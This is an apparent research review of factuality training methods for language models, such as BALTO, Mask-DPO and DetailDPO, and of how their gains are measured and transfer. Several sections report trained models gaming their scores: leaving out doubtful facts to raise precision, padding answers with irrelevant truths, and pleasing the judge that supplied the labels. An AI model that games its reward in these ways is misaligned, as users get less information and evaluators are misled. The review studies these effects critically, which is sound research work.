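|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Penalty on whole false claims | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| No reward for true tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Half the balancing reward | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0 |
| Twice the balancing reward | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8 |
| Fixed reward of +1 for true tokens | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
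| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of true tokens labelled wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Penalising whole claims instead of just the wrong words lowers performance by 15 points, which is the most direct evidence for locating those words. The reward for true tokens matters at least as much, since removing it increases errors and reduces the number of claims. This may be because penalties alone discourage wrong figures without reinforcing the habit of copying correct ones.

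Small gaps in the table may be noise. The percentages in the main results for this benchmark all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 133, which suggests a test set of that size. A five-point difference in error-free answers would then be about seven answers, so the effect of missing 20% of the wrong tokens could be due to chance. The 16-point drop from mislabelling true tokens is too large to be explained that way.

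Li and colleagues conclude that mislabelling true tokens does more damage than missing errors, but the two tests corrupt very different numbers of labels. In an answer with 3 wrong and 60 true tokens, missing 20% of the wrong ones changes 0.6 labels on average, while mislabelling 20% of the true ones changes 12. In the second case, BALTO would penalise 15 tokens, 12 of them true. Surprisingly, the model still learned a lot from such labels.

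### How reliable is the labeller?

The actual labels are much better than that. The human check of 90 answers also covered the extraction of claims and the location of wrong tokens:

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging which claims are false | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens in false claims | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The last row covers only claims that the labeller correctly judged false. Multiplying the last two rows, we find that about 77% of the tokens the labeller marks are wrong, and that it marks about 83% of the wrong tokens.

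Independent tests of similar models give lower figures. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the text that detectors marked with the spans that people had marked in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on documents, and scored the character overlap with F1. GPT-5 scored 42.9%, and people had marked only 31% of the text it marked. The best detector, a small model trained for the task, scored 63.3%. HARPO's reward model scored 50.4% on the same collection. These figures are not directly comparable with BALTO's, because RAGTruth's annotators may have marked more than the smallest wrong part, and different boundaries lower the score. But Li and colleagues also used RAGTruth for training, so they could have tested their labeller on the same human marks.

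Unreliable labels are one reason to assign credit to units larger than tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*S2T-RLHF*, 2026) argue that token-level credit can destabilise training when it comes from noisy preferences between whole responses, so they divide the reward among sentences first. BALTO's labels come from checking individual claims, so this objection applies to it only to the extent that those labels are wrong.

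### Costs and data compared with offline pairs

Offline pairs need labels only once. DetailDPO samples no answers and calls no checker during training, but it needs correct answers that it can corrupt. BALTO needs only questions and their source documents, but it samples eight answers to each question during training and has the labeller check them all. Scoring takes about 32% of each training step, and Li and colleagues estimate that locating the wrong spans adds only another 1%. One pass through the data took about 30 minutes on 16 GPUs.

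Wen and colleagues argue that RLFH takes about as much computation as offline training with FactTune. FactTune needs several answers per prompt and, in their experiments, a 72-billion-parameter judge, while RLFH needs one answer and uses the model being trained as the judge. They report training time only for RLFH, which took under 1.5 hours on 16 GPUs. Long and colleagues avoid repeated checks by recording in advance which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images. They then look up each claim in this table during training, which works only when the possible claims form a short list.

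Li and colleagues also trained a DPO model on pairs from the same labeller, which corrected the untrained model's answers with as few changes as possible. The originals became the rejected responses. On the financial questions, DPO raised the share of error-free answers from 34.6% to only 41.4%, compared with 92.5% for BALTO. Many of these pairs should be close to minimal-edit pairs, so this is evidence against offline training. But the labeller also scored the test, which favours a method that trains directly against its judgements, and the paper gives no learning rate or β for DPO. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judge that labelled the offline pairs also scored the test, which should favour the offline method, FactTune. RLFH still had a higher average FActScore on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.686 against FactTune's 0.645.

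## Do the trained models make fewer errors, or only fewer statements?

The trained models make both fewer errors and fewer statements, in proportions that depend on the method. Most factuality scores measure the share of facts, sentences or whole answers that are correct. A model can raise this share by getting more facts right or by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. To tell these apart, we need the number of correct and false statements before and after training. By these counts, much of Mask-DPO's gain on biographies came from leaving statements out.

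### How omission raises the score

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 facts. It has learned ten of them well and gets nine right, but it has learned the other ten only partly and gets four right. Preference optimisation could lead it to leave out the second ten, or to correct four of its seven errors.

| | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 | 7 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
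| Drops the doubtful ten | 9 | 1 | 90% | 45% | 60% |
| Corrects four errors | 17 | 3 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Precision is the share of stated facts that are correct. Recall is the number of correct facts divided by 20, the assumed number of facts in a full answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The short biography has the highest precision, even though the model has learned no new facts and the biography omits four true ones. Cutting any group of facts that is less accurate than average raises precision. The cut may still be worthwhile, since it also removed six false facts.

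Measures that require a whole answer to be free of errors also favour short answers. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, 74% of ten-claim answers contain no errors, compared with 54% of twenty-claim answers.

Recall depends on what a full answer should contain. Some benchmarks use a fixed number of facts, so trivial ones count as much as important ones. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead extracts a list of facts from retrieved documents and has a language model rate their importance. An answer's recall is the total importance of the facts it covers divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. Omitting details also doesn't lower DetailDPO's error rate, because the test set fixes the list of details and the formula counts a missing value as an error.

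Another option is to compare methods at the same level of accuracy. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to drop its least certain details first, and plots how informative the answers remain as the required accuracy rises. Asking for more detail may not help. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), prompting five models to state every fact the data supported lowered their average recall from 0.60 to 0.47.

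### What Mask-DPO removed

Mask-DPO leaves misleading sentences out of the preference loss. Gu and colleagues compared what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote before and after this training. They counted sentences over the whole test set with ANAH-v2, the model that supplied the training labels, and facts per answer with FActScore.

| | Correct: before | Correct: after | False: before | False: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
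| Own test set, sentences | 461 | 547.6 | 476 | 161.4 |
| Own test set, facts per answer | 5.95 | 5.90 | 21.29 | 18.59 |
| Unseen biographies, facts per answer | 16.83 | 12.16 | 31.57 | 15.24 |

According to the first row, the model made far fewer false statements and more correct ones. On the same questions, FActScore showed 13% fewer false facts but no increase in correct ones. One likely reason for the difference is that ANAH-v2 counts a sentence without any facts as correct.

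The paper's example suggests how this can happen. When asked what a hei-tiki is, the untrained model correctly answered that it is a Māori pendant carved from greenstone and traditionally worn by women. The trained model's answer left out the material and who wore the pendant, but mentioned cultural heritage three times. It also left out the untrained model's unsupported claim that the pendant brings health and prosperity.

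On biographies, the score rose from 30.29% to 39.39%, but the average answer lost 4.7 correct facts along with 16.3 false ones. The cuts were selective, since cutting the same number of facts at random would have removed about 7.3 correct ones. Gu and colleagues note that the new score is close to the 40.47% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the larger model's biographies contained an average of 23.58 correct facts, almost twice as many as the trained model's, and 31.59 false ones.

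FactTune, which uses plain DPO, scored 37.97% on the biographies, with 15.93 correct facts and 23.97 false ones per answer. Mask-DPO produces 8.7 fewer false facts per answer than FactTune, but also 3.8 fewer correct ones. Mask-DPO is therefore the better choice if a false fact does at least 0.43 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The mask doesn't seem to cause the omissions. On Mask-DPO's own test set, a model trained with plain DPO and the same labeller produced 446.6 correct sentences and 206 false ones. Adding the mask increased the number of correct sentences and reduced the number of false ones. Gu and colleagues did not run this comparison on biographies.

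They argue that training changed what the model knows, not only how often it gives its better answers. To test this, they sampled up to 256 answers to each question from the trained and untrained models and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. The trained model led by 23 points with one sample and still led by 13 with 256 (94.1% to 81.0%). They reason that the lead should disappear if the untrained model could give equally good answers but did so less often. However, vague answers can also score highly, so the remaining lead could partly reflect a vaguer style.

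### BALTO's results on three benchmarks

BALTO penalises only the wrong tokens in an answer and rewards the true ones. To check whether the trained model leaves claims out, Li and colleagues multiply faithfulness (the share of answers with no unsupported claims) by informativeness (the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer). This product is the combined score already used to compare BALTO's variants.

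They used RAGTruth, the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval, and ConFiQA, whose documents contradict real-world facts by design. Each cell below gives the product of faithfulness and informativeness, followed by the two scores in that order in brackets, all in per cent. The GRPO version shown rewards the share of correct claims. They ran DPO only on the larger model.

| | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
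|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.2 (68.2, 100) | 40.4 (40.4, 100) | 34.6 (34.6, 100) |
| DPO | 61.2 (72.8, 84.0) | 6.1 (52.4, 11.6) | 24.9 (41.4, 60.2) |
| GRPO | 90.0 (94.5, 95.2) | 67.9 (92.0, 73.8) | 46.9 (91.7, 51.1) |
| FSPO | 92.2 (94.8, 97.3) | 62.1 (73.1, 84.9) | 48.7 (59.4, 82.0) |
| BALTO | 93.8 (97.5, 96.2) | 70.0 (98.4, 71.1) | 53.6 (92.5, 57.9) |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.3 (80.3, 100) | 62.2 (62.2, 100) | 57.1 (57.1, 100) |
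| GRPO | 81.7 (88.0, 92.8) | 47.4 (93.1, 50.9) | 34.1 (78.2, 43.6) |
| FSPO | 94.4 (95.8, 98.5) | 50.0 (87.3, 57.3) | 33.2 (77.4, 42.9) |
| BALTO | 95.2 (99.0, 96.2) | 53.3 (94.0, 56.7) | 37.3 (88.7, 42.1) |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness and the highest product of the trained models in all six settings. Its product is higher than the untrained model's on all three benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, but lower on two of them with Qwen3-4B, where it drops from 62.2 to 53.3 and from 57.1 to 37.3. FSPO often keeps more claims than BALTO but leaves more errors, most clearly on the financial questions with Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, BALTO raises the product from 39.6 to 66.8 on RAGTruth and from 41.9 to 48.4 on finance, where FSPO and GRPO both reach 47.3.

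DPO's informativeness of 11.6% on RAGTruth is surprising because its training pairs were meant to differ as little as possible. But the instructions for correcting an answer allowed deleting a whole sentence when a smaller edit was not enough. Some chosen responses may therefore have had fewer claims than the rejected ones, which would have taught the model to omit claims.

The untrained model's informativeness is 100% by definition, since it is compared with itself. A model that is already highly faithful before training can therefore lose few claims and still match its untrained version. On the financial questions, BALTO would have needed an informativeness of 64% to match the untrained Qwen3-4B, but only 37% to match the untrained Qwen3-8B.

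This comparison may also be unfair to the trained models. If answers are sampled at random, even a second run of the untrained model would not score 100% for informativeness, because each new answer is as likely to have fewer claims than the first as more. If the two answers tied in 10% of cases, the second would have more claims in 45%, so its informativeness would be 55%. The untrained Qwen3-4B's product would then be about 34 on RAGTruth and 31 on finance, both below BALTO's. Li and colleagues report no such second run.

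Informativeness also counts false claims. An answer that drops one false claim and keeps everything else scores zero, as does one that drops nearly everything. The average number of supported claims per answer would measure more directly how much true content BALTO preserves.

### When the judge also supplied the labels

A model can learn to score higher with its judge without becoming more accurate. This may partly explain why Mask-DPO's improvement was 28 points when measured by ANAH-v2 but 6 when measured by FActScore. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using ANAH-v2 for both labelling and testing may exaggerate the result.

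BALTO's labeller, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also scored all three benchmarks. GRPO and FSPO were also trained against this labeller, so comparing the three methods with each other is fairer than comparing them with the untrained model. The human check of 90 answers tested the labeller's labels, not how much the trained models had improved.

Li and colleagues also used a separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, to compare BALTO's answers with those of FSPO and two versions of GRPO. BALTO won 11 of the 12 comparisons, losing only to GRPO with Qwen3-4B on the financial questions, where GRPO won 57.7% of the time. However, they asked the judge to choose the answer people would prefer rather than the more accurate one, and the comparisons did not include the untrained model or DPO.

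On ConFiQA, a program also compared the answers with reference answers. Let $P_c$ be the percentage of answers that match the supplied document and $P_o$ the percentage that match the real-world fact which the document contradicts. The accuracy score is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{P_c - P_o + 100}{2}$$

With Qwen3-8B, BALTO raised this score from 70.6 to 80.2. FSPO lowered it to 66.4, even though the language-model judge had rated the FSPO-trained model's answers as much more faithful than the untrained model's.

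The two measures disagree even more on Qwen3-4B. BALTO raised faithfulness from 80.3% to 99.0%, but accuracy only from 36.8 to 38.6. At that accuracy, $P_o$ exceeds $P_c$ by 22.8 points, so at least 22.8% of the answers matched a fact that the document contradicts. Yet the judge found unsupported claims in only 1% of answers, so either the program misclassified many answers or the judge missed many errors.

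Results on another benchmark, MT-RAG, are more encouraging. Li and colleagues measured how many words the model's answers shared with reference answers. BALTO raised precision from 35.0% to 40.8% and recall from 44.7% to 47.4%, which suggests it did not gain accuracy there just by leaving things out. GRPO improved precision but left recall almost unchanged.

### Rewards that count detail

Some recent methods reward detail as well as precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole response. If an answer makes $T$ claims and a checker finds support for $F$ of them, the reward is

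$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is better than } y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is close to precision, but the extra 1 in the denominator favours longer answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores 0.50 on this term, while one with ten scores 0.91. The second term rewards every supported claim, but each additional one adds less. The third compares the answer with one from a reference model and discourages correct but irrelevant statements.

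The detail term makes the model less cautious. If an answer has 29 supported claims out of 40, adding another claim raises the first term on average only if the claim is at least 71% likely to be correct. Including the detail term with λ = 0.1 lowers that threshold to 62%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

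| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding a reward for detail but not for relevance gave the best precision and the worst win rate, because the model padded its answers with general truths. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote one line about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. The paper's main model is therefore rewarded for precision and relevance, with the weight on detail, λ, set to zero. It made 23% more correct claims than the untrained model and half as many false ones. Different models judged the answers in training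 and testing, but both followed the same claim-checking procedure, VeriScore, and no people checked the results.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently reran the method and did not reproduce these gains. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used about a tenth of the original training, so this is weak evidence against the method. They found stronger evidence of padding, since 36% of biographies from the version they trained for a common benchmark contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. Across the methods that gave long answers, excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points.

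Scoring answers against a checklist of relevant facts reduces the reward for padding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers to each question from the model before training, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that it supported. Their reward combines coverage of this list with the truthfulness of the whole answer. On LongWiki, a test of long answers, rewarding truthfulness alone raised Qwen2.5-14B's precision from 43.5% to 72.4% but cut recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. The combined reward raised precision to 55.2% and recall to 68.1%. Since the checklist comes from the model's own answers, it mainly rewards the model for stating facts it could already produce.

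A model can also keep its true statements without a reward for detail. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 if it did not contradict the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty on drift. Training cut Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative answers.

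A further test on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, checked directly whether the model had learned any facts. When allowed to decline, the trained model did so on 55.2% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had made the model much better at judging when to answer but had added hardly any factual knowledge.

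## Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

The gains partly carry over to new topics when the task stays the same. DetailDPO, for example, keeps about 60% of its improvement on documents from another field. New tasks are riskier, since models that had learned to write more accurate biographies became worse at answering short factual questions.

### New topics in the same task

Mask-DPO's training set has 2,682 topics, each usually a person, place or thing, with three questions per topic. None of these topics appears in its main test, so the 28-point gain measured there with ANAH-v2 already shows transfer to new topics. To find out what drives this transfer, Gu and colleagues shrank the training set in two ways, by dropping whole topics or by dropping questions from every topic.

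| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 (full set) | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics raised the score by 4.0 points in the top row and 1.5 in the middle one. Gu and colleagues also note that adding topics raised the score by about six points per step, while adding questions raised it by about four. This comparison adds no separate evidence, because both routes end at the same full set, so the one that starts lower has to gain more. The 1.5-point lead may also reflect the model leaving more out, since the model trained on more topics wrote 444 correct sentences and 164 false ones, compared with 518 and 206 for the other model.

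They then asked whether training on related topics helps more. They represented each topic as a vector (an embedding), split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them, and trained a model on each group. They repeated this for two models and with embeddings from different sources.

| Source of the embeddings | Llama-3.1-8B: near | Llama-3.1-8B: far | InternLM2-7B: near | InternLM2-7B: far |
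|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 73.4% | 68.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| The other model | 69.2% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenAI | 72.2% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| None (two random groups) | 71.1% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

The near group scored higher than the far group in all six comparisons, by the widest margin when the embeddings came from the trained model itself. Most of the other margins are too small to mean much. On Llama, both groups sorted with InternLM2's embeddings scored below both random groups, and both groups sorted with OpenAI's scored above them, so differences of a point or two probably have nothing to do with distance. The 4.5-point gap is harder to dismiss, but the model trained on near topics wrote fewer correct sentences (500 against 568) as well as fewer false ones (182 against 266) than the model trained on far topics.

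Training on distant topics still raised Llama's score by 19.8 points, about four fifths of the 24.2-point gain from near topics, so most of the gain didn't depend on how closely the topics were related. The model may have learned a general habit, such as leaving out doubtful details.

### A graph of topics?

Gu and colleagues propose a different explanation. They suggest that each model holds its own graph of topics, in which closely linked topics are easy to confuse. A hallucination is then a slip from one topic to a neighbour, as when an answer about Marie Curie credits her with the 1935 Nobel Prize that went to her daughter Irène. Let $\phi(u)$ be the model's vector for topic $u$, $D$ the distance between two vectors, and $P(v \to u)$ the probability that an answer about $v$ slips into information about $u$. The hypothesis is that

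$$\frac{1}{D(\phi(u), \phi(v))} \propto P(u \to v) \approx P(v \to u)$$

Training on questions about Marie Curie makes the model less likely to answer them with facts about Irène. If the model is equally likely to make this mistake in either direction, it should also confuse the two less often when the question is about Irène.

The symmetry is an assumption and isn't obviously true, since a model may well attribute a famous scientist's achievements to an obscure relative more often than the reverse. Gu and colleagues didn't count how many errors were facts that belonged to neighbouring topics, which would have tested the idea directly. Alternatively, neighbouring topics may call for similar kinds of answer. If the test asks about painters, practice on other painters would teach the model which details it tends to get wrong, such as dates and teachers, without changing any links between topics.

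Their other argument is that the trained model kept its lead in the best-of-256 comparison. The lead shrank by ten points, but the trained model was by then close to the maximum score, and its share of false sentences was under a third of the untrained model's (5.9% against 19.0%). The shrinking lead is therefore inconclusive.

Vague answers can score well with ANAH-v2, but not on short questions, where a correct answer has to name the right thing. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer such questions without written reasoning, rewarding each correct answer. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Training on one question set also improved accuracy on the others, except when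 SimpleQA was involved, a set so hard that the models answered at most about 5% correctly before this training.

Here the trained models' lead over the untrained model narrowed substantially as the number of samples grew to 256. The trained models' first or second attempt was about as good as the best of 16 or 32 attempts before training. Yang and colleagues conclude that training made stored facts easier to retrieve and added no new ones. Among questions the untrained model got wrong, the trained model answered about 52% correctly when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared.

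Recall can therefore improve for facts outside the training set, provided the model already encodes them. The result is weaker evidence about credit assignment, because a short answer contains little besides the fact, so a reward for the whole answer already applies mostly to the fact. DPO should have benefited from this too, but it raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions only to 30.5%. Clean preference pairs may not be enough if the model is never trained on its current mistakes.

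### From regulations to finance and medicine

DetailDPO tests transfer to other types of document on the same task. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on regulations and then, without further training, tested it on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and on clinical guidelines. The last column compares each method's improvement over the untrained model on these documents with its improvement on regulations.

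| Detail error rate | Financial filings | Clinical guidelines | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.26 | 0.24 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.20 | 56% and 44% |
| Generic DPO | 0.18 | 0.17 | 62% and 54% |
| DetailDPO | 0.15 | 0.14 | 65% and 59% |

DetailDPO made 17% fewer errors than generic DPO on the financial documents and 18% fewer on the medical ones, compared with 27% fewer on regulations. Its lead shrank only from four percentage points to three, a difference that could be due to rounding.

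Liu and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the benefit comes from minimal edits and that error patterns are the same in every field. The lead is encouraging, but most of the transfer doesn't depend on the edits. Generic DPO accounts for eight of the eleven points gained on financial documents, and fine-tuning alone accounts for five. All three methods taught the model to find requirements in a long text, fill in five slots and quote the source. This skill applies to any document that suits the format.

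The doubts about the generic baseline also apply here, and DetailDPO's extra training on quotations may also have affected these results. DetailDPO's F1 score for citations was six or seven points higher than generic DPO's in both fields. The paper doesn't report the number of test documents, the variation between runs, or the transfer results by error type. A breakdown by error type would be useful because clinical guidelines contain dose limits and conditions, much like regulations, whereas financial filings mostly report figures.

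### From biographies to other tasks

The main negative finding comes from the 2024 paper *Beyond Under-Alignment*, which trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, using DPO and four related methods. It tested the models on 44 further biographies and on three other tasks. The first, FAVA, requires long answers on varied subjects. The second has questions with false premises, such as why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to Niels Bohr. The third has short questions about well-known people, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

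The table shows the DPO results. Two of the rows for each model add further training pairs, explained below.

| | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| Biography pairs | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| with single-fact pairs | 88.1% | 63.7% | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| with trivia pairs | 87.5% | 64.7% | 29.2% | 71.6% |
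| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Biography pairs | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| with single-fact pairs | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |
| with trivia pairs | 91.8% | 71.7% | 50.2% | 77.9% |

Biography training slightly improved the long answers in FAVA, the task most like writing biographies, in nine of the ten combinations of model and method. It lowered accuracy on short questions in all ten. On false premises, Llama-2 improved, but Llama-3 mostly got much worse. The paper gives 8.47% as the largest drop, but this figure matches the drop in Llama-3's average over all four tests, including biographies, when trained with a DPO variant called RSO. On false premises alone, Llama-3 with RSO fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

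The team considered two explanations. Training might have changed the models too little outside biographies (under-alignment), or it might have taught them irrelevant habits, such as vagueness (over-alignment). To test these explanations, the team took responses from the trained Llama-2 models and gave the untrained model the same text up to each token. The team counted a token as shifted if the trained and untrained models ranked it differently. Shifted tokens were about a third as common on FAVA as on biographies, so the team concluded that the models had changed too little.

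That conclusion fits the small gains on FAVA, where they made the measurement. It can't explain why Llama-3 lost 27 to 36 points on false premises, because a drop that large means the model's behaviour changed considerably. A learned habit is a more likely explanation. Every biography prompt in training named a real person and called for a confident account, so the model may have learned to accept whatever a question assumes.

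### Adding pairs about single facts

The team's remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs that each concern one fact. A language model splits the training biographies into atomic facts, and the model being trained then answers several times whether each fact is true. A fact counts as known if every answer is right and unknown if every answer is wrong. APEFT keeps the facts that get mixed answers. In each pair, the prompt is a question about whether the fact is true, the chosen response is the correct answer, and the rejected response is the wrong one. The team trained each model on 2,063 of these pairs in addition to the biographies.

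The paper reports an average gain of 3.45%. This seems to be relative to the untrained models, since the published scores give 3.4 points on that basis. The gain was 5.8 points on Llama-2 but only 1.0 on Llama-3, where the new pairs mostly reversed losses caused by the biography pairs. With all five methods, the new pairs raised Llama-3's accuracy on false premises and short questions but lowered its FAVA score, compared with biography pairs alone.

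A control experiment suggests why. The team replaced the single-fact pairs with pairs of short answers to trivia questions about the same people. In all ten combinations, the trivia pairs improved short answers but made the model worse at spotting false premises. Each kind of pair helped most on the task it resembled. Training on judging statements helped Llama-3 question premises, while training on trivia helped both models answer trivia. Adding more biography pairs sharply reduced accuracy on short questions.

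### Newer tests across tasks

In a broader 2026 comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published factuality methods and tested each version on the same four sets of prompts. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO train on long answers, while KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions. The table shows results for two of the prompt sets.

| | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims |
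|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method gave a substantial improvement on any of the four sets, and two clearly did harm. FAITH's training answers were a word or two long, and the trained model also kept its biographies very short. Its precision on them looks good only because it wrote almost nothing. FactGRPO's model declined 36.8% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 10.8%.

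Each method was run only once and with less training than in the original papers, so these results may understate what the methods can do. None of the token-level methods was tested. The closest is FactAlign, which adds sentence-level labels to its loss, and its small gain on TruthfulQA was not statistically significant.

Preference tuning for general quality shows a similar dependence on the training domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. A language model compared each summary with a human-written one. With DPO, the trained model won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 58.1% on news. With GRPO, it won 62.6% on Reddit posts and 58.8% on news. The two methods did about equally well on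 news, so DPO's larger gap came from its much higher win rate on Reddit posts.

Data from the new domain helped more than the choice of method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write preferred summaries of news articles and used these for DPO, which raised the win rate on news to 78.5%. Using the same model's summaries of Reddit posts raised it only to 62.9%. With a tenth of the news data, the win rate was still 77.1%. However, training on the news data made the summaries monotonous, with those of unrelated articles opening with "The article discusses".

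Minimal-edit pairs might avoid some of this specialisation, because the two responses in each pair share a style. They might also be easy to extend to a new field, but Liu and colleagues didn't try adding a few financial or medical pairs.

### Copying and recalling

DetailDPO may transfer relatively well more because the answer is in the prompt than because of token-level credit. A model that has learned to check a number against its source can do so in any field, but getting better at recalling one person's life doesn't teach it facts about anyone else's.

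In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise, then had them write biographies with and without the subject's Wikipedia article. With the article, training raised an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of error-free biographies from 22.4% to 75.4%. Without it, the share rose from zero to 4.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the model's limited knowledge of the people, which this training doesn't change.

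The measure exaggerates the contrast, because a biography with even one error counts as a failure. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being right, only about 4% of biographies with 14 claims would be free of errors. The number of claims also fell by more than half in both settings, so part of the improvement with the article came from writing less. Qwen3-4B, a second model, also improved with the article, from 17.4% to 55.5%. Its score from memory fell from 9.5% to 0.4%, but the untrained model's figures seem to come from a different set-up, because it covered much more of the expected content than any trained version.

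Gains may not transfer to a new task even when the prompt contains the answer. CL-bench also supplies the material its tasks require, but it scores answers against a checklist of what they should contain. The same reward cut the DeepSeek model's score there from 6.4% to 1.7%, probably because the model had learned to leave things out. A reward that also counted relevance and coverage of the expected content raised the score to 9.5%.

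Two things could therefore explain why DetailDPO's results differ from those from 2024. DetailDPO supplied the documents and kept the task the same, while the biography-trained models had to work from memory on unfamiliar tasks. No published experiment has separated these two causes by training a model on minimal-edit pairs and then varying the task and the presence of a document independently.

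## Do the gains hold in longer documents?

DetailDPO still removes more than half of the errors on documents of 32,000–64,000 tokens, but the trained model makes almost twice as many errors on them as on the shortest inputs. Nobody has published a comparison that shows whether the gains from minimal-edit pairs shrink less with length than the gains from other preference data.

A longer document can mean a longer response or a longer input. A longer response has more shared tokens after the edit, which can dilute the gradient. A longer input adds no terms to the loss, because the model isn't trained to predict the input, but it makes the right detail harder to find. Longer inputs may also lead to longer responses, since fifteen regulations are likely to contain more relevant requirements than one. Liu and colleagues group their tests by input length but don't report response length.

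### Two readings of the same results

The table shows the detail error rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns follow from the published rates.

| Input | Test samples | Untrained | DetailDPO | Gap | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K–16K tokens, 1–3 documents | 1,215 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 14 points | 64% |
| 16K–32K tokens, 3–8 documents | 519 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 18 points | 62% |
| 32K–64K tokens, 8–15 documents | 266 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 21 points | 58% |

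Training prevents 14 errors per hundred details on the shortest inputs and 21 on the longest. Liu and colleagues conclude from this widening gap that the method is especially valuable for long inputs, which is a fair reading for someone who has to check the output. But a gap in points tends to grow whenever there are more errors to remove. The trained model's error rate rises proportionally more with length, by 88% from the shortest inputs to the longest, compared with 64% for the untrained model.

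The fall from 64% to 58% may be noise. DetailDPO would have removed 64% of the errors in the longest inputs if its error rate had been 0.13 instead of 0.15, and a difference of 0.02 could easily arise by chance with 266 samples. It is safest to conclude that the relative benefit stays about the same or shrinks slightly.

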